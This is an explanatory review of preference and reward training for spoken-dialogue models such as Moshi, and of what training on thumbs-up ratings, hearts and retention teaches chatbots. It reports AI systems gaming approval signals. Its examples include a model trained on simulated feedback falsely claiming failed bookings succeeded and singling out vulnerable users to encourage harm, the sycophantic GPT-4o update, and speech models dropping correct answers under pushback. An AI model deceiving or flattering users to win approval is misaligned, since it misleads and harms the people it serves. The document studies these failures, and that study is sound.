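reward = (β / |y|) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the text of the reply, |y| is its length in tokens, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the starting model. If training makes every token 10 per cent more likely, the logarithm is 4.8 for a 50-token reply and 0.95 for a 10-token one, so ordinary DPO gives the longer reply five times the reward. Dividing by |y| gives both replies the same reward.

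### Whose preferences these are

Users' conversations with Moshi supplied the situations in which it failed, but Mistral judged the replies. Wu and colleagues point out that users' reactions to Moshi showed whether they were satisfied, yet their instructions told Mistral to judge each reply in light of the turns before it. If a user objected, "No, I meant the film", Mistral had no instruction to count that against the previous reply. Amazon's method for Alexa, by contrast, depended on the turn after the reply.

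The researchers chose the style of the better replies by asking Mistral for short, very informal answers that were "a bit funny and cheerful". That style suits a chat about jokes better than a question about chest pain. Nobody checked whether the users would have preferred the new replies.

Mistral also had to judge tone from a transcript. One description of good tone was that a reply should be lively and not sound tired, which is hard to tell from words alone. The synthetic user voices restored the users' pauses but not their emotion or emphasis, so Moshi couldn't learn from those either. Intonation also matters for timing, because it helps people tell whether a speaker is pausing to think or has finished their turn.

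### Training Moshi to speak up

About 57 per cent of the 154,301 pairs with separate contexts concerned timing alone, 20 per cent content alone and 23 per cent both. In 82 per cent of the timing-only pairs, Moshi had failed to answer in time, and in the rest it had cut the user off.

The researchers trained Moshi on different parts of this collection and on a smaller final mix. The question score below is the average percentage correct on three sets of factual questions. The safety score is the average of two tests of how the model handles harmful requests, one of which also checks whether it still answers harmless ones. The last column is the number of words Moshi says before it reaches 20 padding tokens. Wu and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of longer replies and faster speech.

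| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Questions | Safety | Words before 20 padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 0 | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Failures to answer only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and failures to answer | 88,400 | 39.6 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All with separate contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
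| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Oddly, the pairs about content raised the question score by only 0.6 points and lowered the safety score by 3.2, while the pairs about silence raised both substantially. There were more than twice as many pairs about silence, which may be part of the reason. Those pairs also contrast saying nothing with a full answer from Mistral, so they could teach Moshi what to say as well as when to say it. A model that talks more also has more chances to mention the right answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

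The extra talking is easier to explain. In every pair about a failure to answer, speaking is preferred to silence, so a model trained only on those pairs gets no examples in which it should have waited. Wu and colleagues say that adding interruptions, where waiting is preferred, moderated the extra talking, but the count fell only from 88.5 to 87.0. Removing most of the pairs about silence lowered it to 51.4, and the question score was only 0.6 points lower than with the full collection. By the percentages in the paper, the final mix kept only about 9,000 of the timing-only failures to answer.

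That is still two and a half times the original count. For live conversations, the researchers also had to set a "padding multiplier" of 2, which presumably makes silence more likely. They chose the value by talking to the model and judging how it felt, so the training data alone hadn't given Moshi a suitable pace.

The training method also mattered. With ordinary DPO on the final mix, the word count was 24.1, but the question score barely changed, at 36.2. With the length-normalised version, raising β from 0.3 to 2 reduced the word count from 51.4 to 34.5 and raised the safety score to 79.3, but lowered the question score by one point. The higher β might be better for a product that people found too talkative.

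The pairs gave mixed results when the researchers used them to train a version of Moshi with a slightly different female voice. Its safety score rose from 66.2 to 77.2 and its score on questions from 37.2 to 38.2, but its word count went from 19.3 to 91.3. The researchers suspect that the recreated conversations interfered with training because they used the first voice. In early experiments with a very different voice, training seemed liable to break down.

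### Why training on the audio tokens hurt

All the results above come from applying preferences only to the text tokens. When Wu and colleagues applied them to the audio tokens too, the question score fell to about 35.4 and the safety score to about 69.8, both slightly below the original Moshi's.

They suggest that the preferred replies had better words and timing but didn't necessarily sound better. Training on their sound would then push Moshi towards arbitrary features of the recordings. The audio tokens also outnumber the text tokens eight to one, so most of the training signal could come from differences unrelated to why one reply was better.

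### What the human raters could judge

Automatic scores missed some of what people noticed in conversation, such as noises that Moshi made during silences, so the researchers also ran a human evaluation. English speakers from several regions talked to the original and trained models about both harmless and unsafe topics. Each conversation lasted between 30 seconds and a little over two minutes, and the conversations totaled four hours per model. Other people then read the transcripts and rated coherence, engagement and helpfulness.

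In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher on all three measures. In longer ones, it stayed ahead on engagement, but the other results were mixed. Wu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the pairs, which mostly correct the first bad reply in a conversation. A model trained on them gets little training in how to recover ten turns later.

The raters could see when each turn started and ended, but they couldn't hear a flat voice or a rushed delivery. On the engagement scale, brief answers scored low, while asking questions and encouraging the user to continue scored high. A model trained to speak up would tend to do well on that scale, whether or not people wanted to keep talking. The people who had talked to Moshi didn't rate it, and the researchers suggest asking them in future work.

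### Separate rewards for pauses and replies

*Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from some of the same researchers, deals with the runaway speech by giving separate rewards for waiting and for replying. Training used short clips from recorded conversations between people. A model heard one speaker and took the other's part several times, and a method called GRPO made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

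The reward depended on what the speaker was doing in the clip. If the speaker was only pausing, the model had to stay quiet. If the speaker had finished or had interrupted, a faster reply earned more. While the speaker was still talking, the model earned points for making backchannels (short sounds such as "uh-huh" that show someone is listening) at about the same times as the real listener. A language model also scored the content of full replies, to keep quick replies from being nonsense.

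The researchers left out one kind of clip at a time to see what each contributed. These are the results for Moshi trained on telephone calls:

| Training | Took over during a pause | Delay before replying |
|---|---|---|
| Original Moshi | 53% | 0.16 seconds |
| All clips | 42% | 0.12 seconds |
| No clips of pauses | 74% | 0.05 seconds |
| No clips of finished turns | 29% | 0.30 seconds |

When trained without clips of pauses, Moshi learned to start speaking at almost any silence, much as it had when Wu and colleagues trained it mainly on failures to answer. When trained on the full set, it interrupted less and replied sooner than the original model, although it still spoke during two pauses in five. It also replied 97 per cent of the time when the speaker had finished, up from 74 per cent.

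These timing scores may overstate how well the models take turns. Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *M3-DuplexBench*, point out that the benchmark can count a model's speech from before the speaker finished as taking a turn, which makes replies look more frequent and faster. Ohashi and colleagues also tested the models in live conversation, and turn-taking scores mostly rose, but the models were talking to OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and Google's Gemini judged them. The study didn't have people rate the models.

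PersonaPlex, an Nvidia model based on Moshi, scored 3.00 on a safety task after training on telephone calls, down from 3.26. Ohashi and colleagues think the friendly, cooperative style of the calls weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Training on a different collection of conversations left the score almost unchanged, at 3.28. Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless*, the published version of the trained Moshi, comes with a warning that the style of the training conversations can affect safety.

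Other teams have tried to keep timing from interfering with content. *ASPIRin* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO produced aggressive, repetitive speech, and avoids this by training only the choice between speaking and staying silent. Even so, Ohashi and colleagues note that its content score fell from 3.89 to 3.73.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, confine training to short windows around events such as the end of a turn. They also reward a reply for starting when the human did, and not simply for being fast:

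reward = exp(−τ² / 2σ²)

Here τ is how early or late the model starts speaking, and σ sets how much error is acceptable. A perfectly timed start earns 1, and one that is off by σ earns 0.61. The paper reports better timing, with about the same performance on reasoning and following instructions.

The trade-off between patience and speed remains, though. *HiPLEX* (2026) made both Moshi and PersonaPlex speak during fewer pauses than GRPO did, but PersonaPlex then took its turn less often and responded more slowly after interruptions. None of these rewards measures users' preferences about how much delay to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. They train models to talk the way people talk to each other, but someone who wants a quick answer from an assistant may not want it to behave like a friend on the phone.

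### Separate preferences for meaning, sound and emotion

Developers can also reward qualities other than timing separately. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 165,700 preference pairs in four sets, one each for meaning, audio quality, intelligibility and emotion. In the last three sets, both replies in a pair had the same words. Software chose the better reply in every pair. In the emotion set, for example, it chose the recording whose emotion was closest to that of the person in the original telephone call.

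The middle row below gives the result of training on the matching set alone, so each figure comes from a different model.

| Training | Meaning (0 to 10) | Audio quality | Transcription errors | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Matching set alone | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| All four sets | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

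Training on all four sets improved everything except emotion, which ended up worse than before any preference training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the AI judge of meaning favoured safe, generic replies, which express little emotion. If so, preferences about what the model said also changed how its voice sounded, even though the developers had a separate set of preferences for emotion.

They pooled the four sets without deciding how much emotion was worth giving up for clearer speech. Listeners could help decide this by comparing a clear but flat reply with a warmer one that was harder to understand. The paper also counts turn-taking as part of conversational quality but has no preference set for it.

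### Keeping preferences away from the sound

*WavAlign* tested other models for the problem with audio tokens. Its method applies preferences only to the words and teaches the sound from example recordings. The results below are for VITA-Audio, which produces text and speech tokens in a single stream. An AI judge scored expressiveness from the audio.

| Training | Knowledge and reasoning (%) | Expressiveness |
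|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on text tokens, combined with examples | 57.6 | 2.91 |

DPO on all tokens did far more damage here than to Moshi. Restricting DPO to the text avoided nearly all of the damage but didn't improve the model much. The full method gave the best results. During training, it gives preferences more weight relative to examples when at least one of the model's attempts is acceptable and the attempts differ clearly in quality. On a second model, Kimi-Audio, the full method raised the knowledge score from 69.1 to 70.8 and expressiveness from 2.56 to 2.90.

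This time people judged the results, in 80 blind comparisons with three raters each. They preferred the trained VITA-Audio 68.8 per cent of the time and the original 17.5 per cent, with the rest ties. They also found the trained model more natural 66.2 per cent of the time and the original 20 per cent. Because the comparison was with the original model, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preferences and how much from the example recordings.

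"Text only" also means something different for Moshi because its text stream includes padding, so preferences about text can change the timing of Moshi's speech. A model without such a stream may need another way to learn timing.

One argument for leaving sound out is that AI judges assess it poorly. *WavAlign* had people and AI judges score up to eight spoken answers to each request. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the training rewards, ranked the answers by meaning, its rankings were fairly similar to people's, with average correlations of 0.50 and 0.58 on the two models' answers. For sound, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.29. Part of that gap may arise because the answers differed less in sound than in meaning, which makes their sound harder to rank.

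Restricting preferences to text protects a model from an AI judge that is bad at evaluating sound, but it also prevents listeners' opinions of the voice from directly affecting training. Human ratings could replace the AI judge, though developers would probably need many raters per recording, or recordings that differ more than a model's own attempts usually do.

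## Thumbs-up ratings and retention: what they taught chatbots, and what voice might change

An AI model chose the better replies for Moshi, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can also train on their approval. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The update made the model so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it within days. Most research on training for approval or retention uses typed chats, so applying it to voice requires some inference.

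### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. OpenAI rewards a model for several things, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

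The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the reward from ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.84 against 0.72. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 against 0.68. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy they caused.

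Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard test results looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial with users was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts their ratings.

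Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and block a launch over problems with honesty or personality even if users' ratings were good. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, cites a document that records a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an AI model to rate chatbots' agreement and flattery. It detected some sycophancy but found no substantial trend towards more of it over time.

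### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a model learned only from users' approval. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which needs only single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up data better than DPO does. They then repeated the process with the new version.

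In one set of conversations, a user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other conversations, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence.

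Few real users would reward all of this, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version of the therapy-style conversations in which only 2 per cent of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only in conversations with them.

Training can find such a small group because tailoring advice to its members raises the average rating. If 2 per cent of users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse, a model that gives everyone honest advice averages 0.96. One that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that tailors its advice averages 1.00. The gain over honesty is only 0.04, but training can still pick it up, and an average across all users would hardly reveal the harm.

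Standard tests didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the behaviour itself, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead.

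The experiments show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often they would. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users approved of. They argue that some real users would give similar feedback. This is most plausible for the booking task, where users can't see the failure.

### Hearts from Meta's users

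Han and colleagues ran a more realistic test with users of Meta's chatbot, who could give a reply a heart. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained a larger Llama 3 model on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
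|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction describes the 28 per cent gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent drop in helpfulness. The version with the lower weight fits the description better.

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the trained model began saying goodbye too soon. In one example, it kept saying goodbye while a user typed gibberish. But the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Per million replies, the higher weight produced about 280 extra hearts and 21,000 extra replies with "bye". In the training data, such replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, which would account for only about 20 of the 280. Much of the rest may have come from the model's more cheerful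 tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, but listeners in the SpeechPref study often preferred answers that ended with one. Hearts and side-by-side votes can therefore have opposite effects on how often a model asks follow-up questions.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked changes in how often users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, it would mainly measure positive tone, and they recommend separate checks for accuracy.

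They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being retained. Yet the most heavily trained model raised the average share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds would rise by only about 0.02 per cent, so the extra hearts are not evidence that more people came back.

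### Candid and agreeable chatbots compared

Newer evidence suggests that users can prefer a less accurate model to a more accurate one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no special instructions. Under repeated pressure to change its answers on a factual test, the objective version got 81.9 per cent right, the default 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

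About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 200 or so used one for feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

These people rated the answers to policy questions, not the factual ones. The policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, had no correct answer, so the ratings show a dislike of being challenged rather than of accuracy itself. People also didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small difference, but these results give no sign that users reward ever more flattery. However, the default was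 already agreeable, siding with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 54.8 per cent for the objective version.

### Longer chats and more return visits on Chai

A thumbs-up can immediately reward a pleasant lie, so a developer might hope that users' long-term behaviour is a safer guide. Chai Research tried this with its app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on records of what Chai's users did after each reply.

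The researchers used two main signals. They counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as unsatisfactory if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The chatbot wrote four possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one to send. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself, which was a version of the open model GPT-J that they had tuned on novels.

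The researchers gave groups of new users different reward models, or none, and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
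| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention gains are relative. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a gain of 30.3 per cent would raise that to about 13. The gains also have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so combining the signals may have been no better than using requests for another reply alone.

Irvine and colleagues' table shows that the reward model that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest extra users, although they write in their abstract that longer conversations translate into retention. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. A company that trained on conversation length because it was quicker to measure could have chosen the wrong reward model.

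Star ratings were less useful for lengthening conversations. The app asked for them on 5 per cent of replies, and 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, while one that predicted whether it would get four lengthened them by 1.2 per cent. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding perfect ones.

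Irvine and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the chatbot's delay, which can't be isolated in the rankings of voice agents. An extra second before each reply shortened conversations by 3 per cent, and two extra seconds by 6.1 per cent. The effect could be larger in speech, where people are used to quick replies.

These signals didn't measure whether the replies were true, or whether users felt better, slept less or regretted the time. Truth matters when a chatbot acts as a mentor, though it may not matter much when it plays a fictional pirate. The signals also couldn't distinguish a user who was enjoying a conversation from one who felt unable to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, and these tactics increased engagement. Irvine and colleagues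 don't report that Chai's chatbots did this, but a reward for continued conversation would favour such tactics. Meta's hearts, by contrast, encouraged the model to end conversations early.

### Four weeks of text and voice

The best evidence on whether voice changes such behaviour comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and compared the groups on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT during the trial.

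In the revised version of the paper, from October 2025, the assigned format had no significant effect on any of these. The original version, from March, had reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that the benefit faded at high levels of use. The revision replaces that finding, so the trial no longer supports claims that voice makes people less lonely. With about 330 people per format, the trial could reliably detect differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but it might have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

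People in the trial who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever format they had. The extra use may have harmed them, or lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a developer who treats time spent as approval may give more influence to users who are doing worse. If every minute counts equally in training, someone who talks for 30 minutes a day has six times as much influence as someone who talks for five.

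Some of the use wasn't voluntary. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which seems to draw on the same trial, says participants had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and got daily reminders. The researchers also told some people to discuss personal topics. In that group, 43.1 per cent of conversations were about emotional support, compared with 9.6 per cent among people who could talk about anything.

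According to the paper's full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. If so, people may return to a chatbot partly because they have used it before, even if they first used it only because someone told them to. A company that put voice first in its app could create some of the preference it later measured.

People can also form a habit without becoming attached to anyone. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later whether they were still doing it. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the word games were more habit-forming.

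### Sycophancy in spoken conversations

Speech models can be sycophantic whether or not developers train them on listeners' ratings. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) introduced SYAUDIO, a sycophancy test with 4,319 audio questions. For most of the test, they let a model answer, then questioned its answer or suggested another one. In some cases, they put a misleading hint in the request itself. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

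To measure the effect of speech, the researchers presented the same maths and ethics questions, and the same user challenges or hints, both in writing and aloud. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models changed.

| Model | All written | Only the challenge spoken | Only the question spoken | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 20.5 |
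| GPT-4o mini models | 3.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 23.9 |
| Average | 14.1 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 41.5 |

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, raises the average. The two commercial systems changed far fewer answers, but they still changed about six times as many in speech as in writing.

Some of these changes may come from confusion rather than sycophancy, since a model that has lost track of a spoken question could also drop a correct answer. Yao and colleagues suggest that both may be involved. In the main part of the test, where the question was audio and the challenge was text, models that changed their answers usually adopted the user's suggestion. They did so more than 60 per cent of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Picking at random from the three other options would match the suggestion about 33 per cent of the time. All of these models are at least a year old, so newer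 ones may resist better. Further training on 5,000 examples made the open models less likely to give in.

People encounter sycophancy in real spoken conversations. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk to GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. About 450 of the 616 participants had conversations, which averaged around ten minutes, and the rest only recorded their own views. In some conversations, GPT-4o was told to argue for one side, and in others it had no assigned position.

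An AI model reviewed the transcripts and found that GPT-4o almost always avoided really challenging users' views. This avoidance affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds. Opinions still moved, mostly towards the side GPT-4o argued for. When it had no assigned position, they moved in the pro-feminist direction. Frantzi and colleagues warn that satisfaction may hide this influence. A developer who looked only at users' ratings could therefore miss that a voice assistant had changed people's opinions.

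The study had no text group, so it doesn't show that voice made GPT-4o more sycophantic or more persuasive. The reviewing model worked from transcripts, so it could identify praise and softened disagreement, but not a warm tone that made a neutral sentence sound like agreement.

### Ratings from people who aren't looking at a screen

People who are cooking or driving can't easily press a thumbs-up button, so voice users could be badly under-represented in the ratings. For example, if 20 per cent of an app's conversations are spoken, and people rate spoken answers a tenth as often as written ones, only 2.4 per cent of the ratings will come from voice users. A model trained on all the ratings would mostly learn what readers like, and its spoken answers would reflect that. OpenAI didn't say in either of its explanations of the GPT-4o update whether any of the ratings it used came from voice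 conversations.

Users who do rate a spoken answer may no longer be judging what they heard. If they open the app later and read the transcript, they may notice a factual error they missed by ear, but a list that was tedious to listen to may look neat and helpful. If they rate from memory, they may judge the end of the conversation or their general mood instead of a particular answer. A developer could distinguish these cases by recording whether the screen was on, whether the user had opened the transcript, and how long after the answer the user rated it.

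Asking people aloud for feedback, as Alexa did with some users, would reach more of them but miss those who had already told the assistant to stop. Asking after every answer would also be annoying, so developers could only ask occasionally.

Training on heart reactions made the text of Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and training on similar ratings of speech could make an end-to-end model sound warmer or more admiring. A sycophancy test that used only transcripts would miss this change in tone. Speech can also reveal a user's age, distress or loneliness, which might help a model single out easily influenced people, as Williams and colleagues' model did from written details. None of the experiments discussed here tested either possibility, but both follow from speech giving the model more information about users and more ways to please them.

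Time spent is harder to interpret in speech because listening takes longer than reading. The spoken answers in the 2026 rating experiment would look 72 per cent more engaging than the same answers in writing if engagement were measured by minutes of use. A short conversation may also be a success if the user interrupted once they had heard enough.

Return visits may be even less informative for voice assistants than for chatbots, because people may come back mainly for convenience, such as to set a timer. A developer can control for convenience by randomly assigning users of the same device to one of two versions, much as Chai did in its app. If more people return to one version, the reason is probably something in that version. It could be giving better answers or making users more attached, so the developer would also need to check a sample of answers for accuracy and ask people in both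 groups about their loneliness and dependence.
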